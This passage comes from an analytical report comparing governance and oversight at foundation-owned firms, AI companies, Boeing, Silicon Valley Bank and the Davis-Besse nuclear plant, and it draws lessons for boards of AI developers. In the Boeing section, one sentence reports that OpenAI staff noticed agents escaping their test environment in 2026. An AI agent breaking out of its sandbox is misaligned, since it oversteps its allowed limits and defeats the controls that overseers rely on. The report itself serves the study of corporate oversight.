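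The Foundation used this power in 2025. Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024, as its American competitor Eli Lilly gained ground in weight-loss drugs. In May the company announced that its chief executive would leave. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former Novo Nordisk chief executive, began attending board meetings as an observer.

By October the Foundation and the board could not agree on how many directors to replace. The board's chair, Helge Lund, wanted to add some new expertise and keep some continuity, but the Foundation wanted a bigger change. Sørensen thought the board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing. Lund and six other independent directors, who made up seven of the eight directors elected by stockholders, announced that they would not stand again. At a special meeting in November, the Foundation's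 votes ensured that its candidates won, and Sørensen became chair of the company as well as the Foundation.

Some investors objected to one person holding both positions, and to losing so many independent directors at once. These are serious concerns, because independent directors are supposed to protect a company's smaller stockholders from the largest one. The other investors owned 72% of the company but could not have stopped the change even by all voting against it.

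The Foundation succeeded where OpenAI's nonprofit board had failed in 2023, but it had a much easier task. It wanted Novo Nordisk to compete better, which other investors and most employees presumably wanted too. Nobody had to give up a profitable product for the mission. The episode shows that a foundation with enough votes can replace a board within weeks, but not that it could do so if investors and staff both resisted.

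### Research on companies owned by foundations

Denmark is the best place to study foundation ownership because foundations control many of its large companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Much of the research comes from Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), he and Caspar Rose compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies. The foundation-owned companies did at least as well on profitability and stock returns. This was surprising because a foundation has no owners to press it for better performance.

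*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and three colleagues, 2018), a study of Danish companies' time horizons, found that foundation-owned companies survived longer than others, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. The last finding is ambiguous, because a company that rarely changes its managers may be patient or putting up with bad ones.

These studies cannot easily separate the effect of foundation ownership from the characteristics of the companies that foundations come to own. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation after it has become profitable and stable, so a business that fails early is never transferred. The companies that foundations own might have lasted just as long under a family or ordinary investors. Researchers can compare companies of similar age, size and industry, but they cannot assign companies to foundations at random, and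 founders often know things about a company's prospects that do not appear in its accounts.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, partly avoids this problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. In a sample of more than 100 Danish companies, those whose foundations kept more distance from management, for example by having separate boards, tended to perform better. Hansmann and Thomsen attribute this to a separate foundation board's ability to judge the company more objectively. Successful companies may also find it easier to keep the boards separate, so the direction of causation is uncertain. Still, the finding favours Anthropic's arrangement, in which no trustee is a company director, over the heavy overlap between OpenAI's two boards. It also gives some support to the investors who objected to Sørensen chairing both the Foundation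 and Novo Nordisk.

All these studies measure commercial success, and most of the foundations in them benefit directly from it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for instance, exists to give the company a stable basis and to pay for medical research, diabetes care and other good causes. Fried and Reiter argue that its interests align closely with those of investors because it needs the company's dividends. The Hershey Trust, which has about 80% of the votes at the American chocolate company, likewise uses its income to support a school. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, could require the company to give up a profitable model. Danish companies' good results are therefore weak evidence about how well a foundation protects the public from the company it controls.

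### Who should be able to end a mission body?

Fried and Reiter's paper, which Gioino reported on in June 2026, puts Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate category. In each company, people who choose their own successors can override outside investors to pursue a mission that may conflict with profit. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia and the German engineering company Bosch also have mission bodies, but they have no outside investors.

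Critics usually fear that mission bodies will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter warn that they may also do too much. Companies can reward managers for higher profits, but a benefit to humanity is very hard to measure and reward. A mission body that answers to nobody may therefore hurt investors and also set back its own mission, which they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats and he helped to choose the new board.

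Their remedy is to let a large majority of investors end the arrangement. They expect investors to tolerate a mission body that acts when humanity is really in danger, and to remove one that behaves unreasonably. They admit that the threat of removal also makes the mission body more likely to do too little. They predict that few companies will copy the versions that investors cannot end. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted a mission body at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

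Ben & Jerry's fits this argument less well than the paper suggests. The paper calls the company's directors "fully insulated" from investors, yet Magnum emptied the board of independent directors within weeks of becoming the owner. The paper responds that the legality of this was disputed, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. The August ruling, which came after the paper was written, did not decide whether Magnum had acted lawfully, but it made the directors' position look much weaker than "fully insulated" implies.

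The directors' failure over the West Bank also had as much to do with their lack of power as with their lack of accountability. They could announce an end to sales but could not stop Unilever from transferring the rights to Zinger. If they could have blocked the transfer, they would still have hurt Unilever's investors, but they might have achieved their aim.

The proposed remedy, an override by a supermajority of investors, would not have worked at Ben & Jerry's either. Unilever owned all the stock, so it could have dismissed the directors by itself on the day they announced the boycott. Few people would call a board independent if its parent company could dismiss it over the first serious disagreement. An override of this kind makes sense only when many separate investors have to agree.

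Novo Nordisk is a better fit, though it suggests that the power to end a mission body is not the most important question. Its other investors cannot remove the Foundation, but Fried and Reiter expect only minor conflicts between them because both want the company to make money. By their account, investors have little to fear from a permanent mission body whose aims depend on profit. The power to end a mission body matters most when its aims conflict with profit, which is also when investors have the strongest financial reason to use that power.

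The paper favors Anthropic's design over OpenAI's because, at the time of writing in May 2026, Anthropic's stockholders could override the trust. Since Anthropic went public, that power appears to belong to its founders and employees, whose decisions the trust is meant to check. Magnum was in a similar position when it rewrote the rules for the directors who were supposed to restrain it.

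## Boeing and what the law requires a board to monitor

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's lacked the power to carry out their decisions. Boeing's board had that power, including the right to dismiss the chief executive, but knew very little about the safety of the company's aircraft. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

Stockholders sued the directors in Delaware, and the most detailed account of the board's conduct is the judge's opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). Judge Morgan Zurn took the stockholders' allegations as true, as judges must when deciding a motion to dismiss, and no trial ever tested them. But the stockholders had obtained more than 630,000 pages of Boeing's records, so the dates, agendas and emails are fairly reliable, though what the directors knew or intended is more open to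 dispute.

### What the directors heard and did not ask

Boeing's directors included a retired admiral, a former airline chief executive and the head of an electricity company that runs nuclear plants. The board had five committees, none responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Mid-level managers handled employees' safety complaints through a system with no link to the board. John Briggs, a former director, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

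In August 2011 Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an older design with larger engines, to compete with a new Airbus. Three people present recalled that directors asked about engine options, schedules and contract penalties, but that nobody asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The board then left the rest of the programme to the chief executive.

The new engines tended to tilt the nose up in flight. Boeing's engineers compensated with software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single external sensor, so one false reading could send the aircraft into a dive. Boeing found that a fault could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but assumed that pilots would need only four. The pilots' manuals did not explain the software. None of these problems reached the board before the first crash.

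| Date | Event | What the directors heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people | A week later the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emailed them that the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS |
| 12 November | The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS | One director forwarded a summary, and Muilenburg told the board the claim was "categorically false" |
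| 23 November | Management held a call about the crash | Attendance was optional, and nobody kept minutes |
| 16–17 December | The board held its first regular meeting since the crash | It set aside five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash |
| 24–25 February 2019 | Boeing was working on a software fix | The board put off its own investigation until regulators had finished theirs |
| 10–13 March | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and the regulator grounded the fleet | The board discussed grounding only after the regulator had acted |

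Muilenburg bears much of the blame for what the board did not know. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years unless it was fixed. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own assessment, but management kept telling the directors that the aircraft was safe.

Still, the directors had read in the press that the software might be dangerous, and management's notes for the November call explained MCAS. Zurn found no record of any director asking for more written information about the software, the sensor or how Boeing had won the FAA's approval. One director, Arthur Collins, proposed a full meeting on quality and safety, but only after the second crash. He recalled that the medical device company Medtronic had opened every board meeting with product safety.

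The directors argued that they had regularly discussed safety, visited factories and followed the FAA's review of the aircraft. Zurn replied that they had followed the review mainly to see whether production was on schedule. Passing a regulator's checks did not show that the board had its own way of learning about safety risks.

### Caremark, Stone and Marchand

The duty of oversight comes from a case about a health care company whose employees had allegedly broken laws governing medical providers. Allen (1996) first recognised the duty in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. He found that Caremark's directors appeared to have made the good-faith effort the duty requires, and he approved a settlement. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

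Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in a case about the bank AmSouth. The bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees did not report suspicious transactions, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. It had rules on reporting, but an employee had not followed them. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, upheld the dismissal of the claims against fifteen present and former directors. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* quotes the two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

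- they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls";
- they had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations".

In both cases, directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty. That knowledge makes the breach a form of disloyalty rather than carelessness, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it.

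Plaintiffs had more success in 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived a claim against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people (Skadden, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). Strine (2019) held in that case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, that a board could not leave the safety of its main product to managers' discretion. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that the facts were unusual and that such claims remained very hard to win.

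Aircraft safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell, and Zurn let the stockholders proceed on both grounds, that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. She relied partly on Collins's emails to infer that directors knew they had fallen short. Another director, David Calhoun, had also told newspapers that the board met "very, very quickly" after the Lion Air crash and considered grounding the fleet, but the stockholders said both claims were false.

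Few plaintiffs get this far, because an oversight claim belongs to the company and the directors normally decide whether the company sues. Stockholders can take over only if they show that at least half the board cannot judge the claim impartially, for instance because those directors would probably be liable themselves. They must show this with specific facts, usually before they can question anyone under oath, and facts that show only gross negligence are not enough.

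Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, the largest recovery for an oversight claim in Delaware. Insurers paid all of it, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022). The money went to Boeing and covered about 1% of the company's $22.5 billion estimate of what the crashes and the grounding had cost it. The directors admitted no fault and might not have been found liable at trial. The stockholders' own lawyer thought it would have been very difficult to prove them liable for failing to prevent the first crash, though he considered the claim about the months between the crashes stronger.

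One stockholder, Walter Ryan, objected that even a modest personal payment by the directors would have discouraged others from making the same mistakes. Zurn answered that no court had found the directors liable, and that the settlement brought reforms a trial could not have brought. Ryan's point about deterrence is still persuasive. If the largest settlement of its kind cost the directors nothing, the prospect of paying damages gives other directors little reason to be careful, and they have more to fear from damage to their reputations.

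### The new safety committee and the missing bolts

Before the settlement, Boeing's board had created a temporary committee on aircraft safety in April 2019 and a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August. The settlement required every member of the permanent committee to be independent. It also required at least three directors to have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and created a confidential channel for employees who dealt with the FAA. By 2022 Boeing had corrected most of the failings that Strine had listed in the Blue Bell case.

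| Failing | Boeing before April 2019 | Boeing in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No committee for safety | None | A committee that met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| No regular reports from management | The chief executive chose what to send | The safety chief briefed the board twice a year, and news of serious incidents was due within 24 hours if practicable |
| No regular discussion | The board often met without mentioning safety | Safety came up at every board meeting |
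| Bad news stayed with management | Employees' warnings never reached the board | Directors received reports on defects, poor records and alleged retaliation |

On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers removed four bolts and opened the door plug, then closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the closed plug.

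Stockholders sued again, but this time Zurn (2026) dismissed their oversight claims, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August 2026. The plaintiffs had devoted 95 pages to warnings that directors received over three years. She held that these warnings mostly concerned general risks, which management was already trying to reduce, or had no clear connection with the missing bolts. If every report of a problem could prove bad faith, a board that asked for more reports would increase its own legal risk.

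Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) describes the decision as a reminder that judges examine what a board did and do not assume every disaster was its fault. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm defended Boeing's directors, emphasise how much deference directors receive.

The committee clearly improved the board's response, but its value to the public is harder to judge. The committee met within a day of the door-plug accident and twice more in the following week, and members visited the factory on 18 January. After the Lion Air crash, the directors had waited 25 days before holding a call, which was optional.

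The committee did less to prevent the accident. Directors knew that Boeing's workforce was inexperienced, that Spirit was delivering defective fuselages and that some factory records were unreliable, and all three problems contributed to the accident. In 2023 management reported that its efforts to stop workers from wrongly certifying steps as complete had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Nobody had told the directors specifically about missing bolts or door plugs, and a committee cannot inspect every aircraft, but it could have insisted on slower production until the records improved. The FAA did something similar after the accident by capping 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

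The plaintiffs also accused the board of setting production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn treated the targets as a business decision because the plaintiffs had not shown that the targets broke any law. Delaware judges distinguish the risk that a company will break the law from the risks of its business. Directors may not knowingly choose to break the law, but they have wide discretion over business risks. No Delaware judge has held directors liable for an oversight failure that involved business risk alone.

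The duty of oversight therefore covers whether a board has a way to learn of serious problems and whether it deliberately ignores them, but not whether a well-informed board took too much lawful risk.

### Time, expertise and information

Part-time directors have little time for matters as technical as aircraft software. Directors of public companies spend roughly 250 hours a year on each board, or about five hours a week, according to surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, an American membership body. Those hours have to cover pay, accounts, strategy and acquisitions as well as safety. Boeing's temporary committee held 18 fact-finding sessions after the crashes, and its chair was the only director present at more than half of them.

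Many directors also sit on several boards. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, found that large American companies where most outside directors held at least three board seats were less profitable than others, and that their boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. This is consistent with directors being overstretched, though weak companies may simply find it harder to recruit directors with time to spare.

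Technical expertise helps directors understand what they read, but it does not necessarily make them cautious. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and accepted them because stockholders stood to gain. AI companies should therefore be wary of treating technical knowledge as a substitute for a commitment to safety. A director who has built AI models may spot a bad test result sooner than a banker would, but may also be more eager to see the model released.

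Directors' lack of information is probably the hardest of these problems to solve. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, studied what happened when new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at those that were hard to understand. An AI developer surely belongs in the second group, since even its own researchers cannot fully explain how its models work.

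Directors also depend for information on the people they are supposed to supervise. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which a chief executive who shares more information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere. The tougher the board, the less the chief executive wants to tell it, so stockholders can be better off with a friendlier one. A friendlier board may help with ordinary business advice, but it is a poor solution for safety, where the board most needs to hear what the chief executive would rather not report. Boeing's directors were fairly friendly to Muilenburg, but he still told them that the aircraft was safe.

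### A warning before an AI model's release

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on a Monday, and on the Thursday before, a tester warns that the model could help an amateur break into a water company's control systems. The company releases it anyway, criminals use it for such an attack, and the resulting lawsuits cost the company billions. Its stockholders then sue the directors for breaching their duty of oversight. Their chances would depend on what happened between the warning and the release.

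| What happened to the warning | Would an oversight claim succeed? |
|---|---|
| It stayed with a manager, because the board had no committee, reports or other system for safety | Possibly, as at Blue Bell |
| It reached the directors, who knew the release would be illegal and ignored the warning | Possibly, if the plaintiffs can prove what the directors knew |
| It reached the directors, who asked management about it and accepted a mistaken assurance | Almost certainly not |
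| It reached the directors, who believed it but thought a lawful release was worth the risk | Almost certainly not |

The last row is the most worrying for the public because the directors understood the danger and accepted it on behalf of people who had no say. They are less exposed to liability under the duty of oversight than directors who never set up a reporting system, although their decision may be worse.

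The outcome could change if a law prohibited the release. Airlines and food companies have had detailed safety rules for decades, so a warning at Boeing or Blue Bell could easily point to a legal violation. Laws on advanced AI are much newer and rarely specify when a model is too dangerous to release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, instead requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the directors knew a release would break the company's own framework, they would also be knowingly breaking the law. At OpenAI, the mission-only rule on safety and security could apply even if no law prohibited the release.

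OpenAI and Anthropic both have board-level safety committees, so a claim that either board had no system would probably fail. A harder case would resemble OpenAI's summer of 2026, when staff noticed agents escaping their test environment weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If nobody told the committee, stockholders could argue that the reporting system did not work. Strine treated unreported warnings at Blue Bell as evidence of a missing system, but that board also had no safety committee or regular reports. Under the two-part test, even a system that works badly usually protects directors.

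An oversight lawsuit would also do little for the victims, because any damages go to the company and the suit normally comes only after the harm. Boeing's directors had $550 million of insurance, which would cover only a small part of the losses from a serious AI disaster.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Several researchers have proposed giving the boards of AI companies a source of information that management does not control. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argues in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that each leading developer should have a team that checks how well the company manages risk. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. It could also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

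Schuett's earlier paper, *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*, explains how such a team would fit with the rest of the company. Researchers and product managers are the first line, since they build the models and deal with the risks day to day. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line, and they advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third line and check whether the other two are doing their jobs. In the water company example, the product team would fix the model, the risk specialists would decide whether the fix met company rules, and the auditors would check that such warnings reached the board.

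Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a different kind of internal audit, in which employees examine a particular AI system before its release. They document its purpose and likely effects, test it and then weigh the remaining risks. Such an audit could catch a dangerous model, but Schuett's version is more useful for finding out whether the company's whole safety process works, including the parts nobody has thought to question.

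Experts broadly support these ideas. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices, including an internal audit team and a permanent risk committee of the board. Most respondents agreed with 49 of the 50. However, agreeing in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, and the respondents had little evidence from AI companies to base their answers on. Schuett accepts that there is little proof that internal audit works, that it is expensive and slows a company down, and that it depends on capable auditors who are willing to report bad news.

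Boeing's history suggests that internal audits also need to cover product safety. The company had an internal audit group throughout the development of the 737 MAX. Every year the group submitted an audit plan based on a company-wide risk review, but both the review and the audits concentrated on production and finance. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by having its auditors check spending, privacy and cybersecurity while leaving the behaviour of its models to the research teams.

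The auditors would also need protection from the managers they examine. Under the profession's usual standards, the board approves the chief auditor's appointment, dismissal and budget. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could have these powers, which would give it staff of its own. Anthropic's trustees could use their right to information to request the auditors' reports directly. A useful first audit at either company would trace ten recent safety warnings from employees to find how far up each one went, how long it took and who decided to stop it there.

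## Banks and nuclear plants: outside supervisors over the board

Unlike internal auditors, who can only warn a board, government inspectors at American banks and nuclear plants can make it act. The company has to let them in and carry out their orders even if its directors disagree, and it can lose the right to operate. Nuclear operators have also inspected one another since 1979. Outside oversight did not prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in 2023, or the corrosion that brought the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio close to a serious accident.

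### How the government supervises a bank

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, shares bank supervision with other federal agencies and the states. Its Regulation YY, adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, requires a large bank's board to have a risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex company. The bank must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive.

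Examiners check whether these people do their jobs, and have a legal right to see the bank's records and question its staff. Each year they rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six subjects, including management, capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time).

The largest banks also face stress tests, in which the Fed imagines a severe recession and estimates each bank's losses. A bank might have capital equal to 10% of its risk-adjusted assets. If the Fed estimates losses equal to 6% of those assets, the bank would end the recession with 4%, below the legal minimum of 4.5%. It must therefore hold at least 10.5% in normal times or accept limits on its dividends and bonuses.

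When examiners find a problem, they can choose from a series of increasingly forceful steps.

| Step | Effect | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | The bank must fix a problem within a reasonable time | The bank and its supervisors |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank must start fixing a serious or repeated problem at once | The bank and its supervisors |
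| Memorandum of understanding | The board agrees in writing to specific changes | The bank and its supervisors |
| Formal order | Supervisors can impose binding limits, for example on dividends or growth | Usually the public |
| Closure | The authorities take over the bank | The public |

In 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, from growing until it improved its governance. The limit lasted seven years. No AI company's mission body has restrained its company for close to that long.

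### An inspection at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits. In early 2022, examiners from the Federal Reserve's San Francisco branch and California's bank regulator inspected how its board and managers handled risk. Records of such inspections are normally secret, but after the bank collapsed, the Fed decided that the public interest outweighed confidentiality and published them in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials*.

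The examiners found that the board's risk committee had never met the chief risk officer in private. That committee and the audit committee relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor, although part of their job was to challenge him. Risk had little effect on managers' pay. The internal auditors had left the bank's risk department out of their plans for 2020 and 2021, despite signs that it was weak. SVB had a risk committee, internal auditors and the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends for AI developers, but none of them worked properly.

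The examiners discussed their findings with the board on 23 May and with management four days later. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) addressed its letter of 31 May to the board and sent copies to the chief executive, the chief auditor and the federal deposit insurer. The letter listed three matters requiring immediate attention: the board's own effectiveness, the risk programme and internal audit. The bank had until 31 August to produce plans for fixing them, and it could appeal. Anyone who disclosed the letter without permission risked criminal penalties, so depositors and investors could not react to it.

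SVB hired new risk officers and wrote the plans. Its directors were slow rather than defiant, which may have made it harder for the examiners to justify stronger action. If the bank had done nothing, the examiners could have moved to a memorandum or a formal order.

A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) letter about an August 2019 inspection of SVB shows how little a required committee can guarantee. After eleven days at the bank, examiners concluded that its risk committee met Regulation YY's requirements. They also dropped a demand for better stress testing, partly because a 2018 law had freed banks of SVB's size from the official tests. Those tests might have missed the problem anyway, because SVB failed after short-term interest rates rose, and the Fed's 2022 recession scenario kept them near zero.

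### How the bank failed under supervision

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion. California's regulator closed it on 10 March.

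In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) called this "a textbook case of mismanagement" but also blamed its own supervisors for acting too weakly. Most of the details below come from one chapter of that review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

| Date | At the bank | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Its liquidity tests rested on unrealistic assumptions | Issued six findings, but postponed a lower rating for governance |
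| April 2022 | The chief risk officer left | Chose not to cite the vacancy as a violation |
| August 2022 | Its own test showed that it could fall $18 billion short within 30 days | Lowered its management rating, but still called its liquidity sufficient |
| October 2022 | Managers changed the test's assumptions, which cut the measured need for cash by about $13 billion | Planned to review the changes in 2023 |
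| December 2022 | Customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Warned senior Fed officials in a memo |
| March 2023 | The bank collapsed | Were still drafting a memorandum of understanding |

The chief risk officer's post stayed empty for about eight months, until December 2022. The gap was serious, but probably more a symptom than a cause. Supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the departing officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new and still learning about the bank, ran the department.

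SVB's board received important information late or not at all. One measure of the long-term danger from rising interest rates had exceeded the bank's limits for years. Managers told the risk committee about this, but the Fed found no evidence that the full board knew. Managers gave the board their first substantial report on the year's deposit losses in November 2022, four months before the collapse. They had also responded to bad results from the bank's models by changing the models. In April 2022 they assumed that depositors would stay longer, which made the interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing it.

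Supervisors had 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*. Twelve were urgent. In the list published by the Federal Reserve, 13 of the 31 concern computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six concern liquidity and one concerns interest-rate modelling. A director reading all 31 could easily have missed the few that threatened the bank's survival. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared this style of supervision to management consulting and argued that examiners needed better priorities more than tougher rules.

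Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, went further in October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings since 2019 addressed SVB's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. The Fed's list includes findings on liquidity, which contradicts her claim if it is taken literally. But those findings criticised the bank's methods and did not order it to raise more cash, so she has a reasonable point about what they missed.

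### Why the supervisors waited

Even when supervisors recognised serious problems, they acted slowly. They considered lowering the governance rating in November 2021 but did not do so until the following August. By then they thought the problems were "not correctable in the normal course of business", in the words of a letter that the Federal Reserve (2023) later released. The lower rating normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, but nearly seven months later the memorandum was still a draft that several agencies had to review.

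The supervisors' reasons were ordinary. SVB was profitable, and its risks had not yet caused losses. Another team had rated it satisfactory only months before, and the new team wanted more evidence before reversing that judgement. The Fed's supervisory staff had also shrunk by 3% from 2016 to 2022, while the assets of American banks grew by 37%. In 2022 officials in Washington nonetheless rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong".

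The 2023 review partly blamed the Fed's political leaders. Staff told the reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. A second review, which Bowman commissioned from the consultancy Starling, rejected this explanation in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that the second review blamed a long-standing "culture of risk aversion" and confusion over who could make decisions. Some examiners thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain.

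Neither review is fully independent. Fed staff conducted the first, and the employees they interviewed had a motive to blame their superiors. The second review's independence is more doubtful. In a June letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, senators wrote that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, who had led the earlier loosening of the rules, and that Bowman had voted for the loosening. The Fed has not released Starling's full report. Still, both reviews found that examiners had enough information to act sooner but waited for more certainty.

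Bowman has since required monthly reports of unresolved concerns to senior supervisors. She also plans to put a single leader in charge of each of five regions because committees had given staff "plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Clearer responsibility should help. But she has also cut staff, and in February 2026 Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* reported that the Fed would raise the threshold for new warnings. According to Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*, superiors sidelined some examiners after banks complained to her. Examiners who saw this would have another reason to wait.

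### Licences and inspectors at nuclear plants

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, to run a commercial reactor. It must show how the design would cope with possible accidents, and the NRC's engineers check its analysis. The licence sets detailed operating limits. If a reactor goes outside them, its operators must correct the problem within a fixed time or shut the reactor down, without waiting for an order.

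The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. They have offices there and the same access as regular employees. They watch repairs, read records and attend meetings, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC publishes most of the inspectors' reports. It grades findings by colour, from green (least serious) to red (most serious), and inspects plants with serious findings more often.

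The NRC can also order an immediate shutdown. It did so at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

### How corrosion at Davis-Besse went unnoticed

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid. Metal tubes pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and heat and pressure can crack them. Water that seeps out through a crack evaporates and leaves acid deposits that can eat into the lid.

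According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry considered this danger and concluded in 1993 that leaks would be found before they did much damage, and the NRC agreed. Neither had much experience with such corrosion. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* lists only two earlier cases, both in 1987.

Warning signs appeared at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant years before anyone understood them. From 1999, acid deposits repeatedly fouled the air coolers around the reactor, and staff had to change rust-clogged filters far more often than usual. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the resident inspectors knew about the deposits and filters but did not see them as a serious warning. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant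 less. Measured leakage stayed below the licence's limit for leaks of unknown origin.

In 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at another plant, the NRC asked operators of the reactors most at risk to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled its Davis-Besse reactor in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant, then dropped it when the company agreed to shut down on 16 February. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, calls this part of a wider failure to enforce safety rules. The GAO more specifically criticised the NRC for using a risk estimate that was too low, and noted that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

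In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. If it had burst, emergency systems would have had to keep the fuel from overheating.

The NRC sent a special inspection team within about a week. The inspectors could examine the damaged lid, collect records and interview anyone at the plant. They presented their findings at a public meeting in April and published a report in May. The NRC had also told FirstEnergy that the company could not restart the reactor without approval. FirstEnergy would have kept losing money on an idle plant if it had done nothing.

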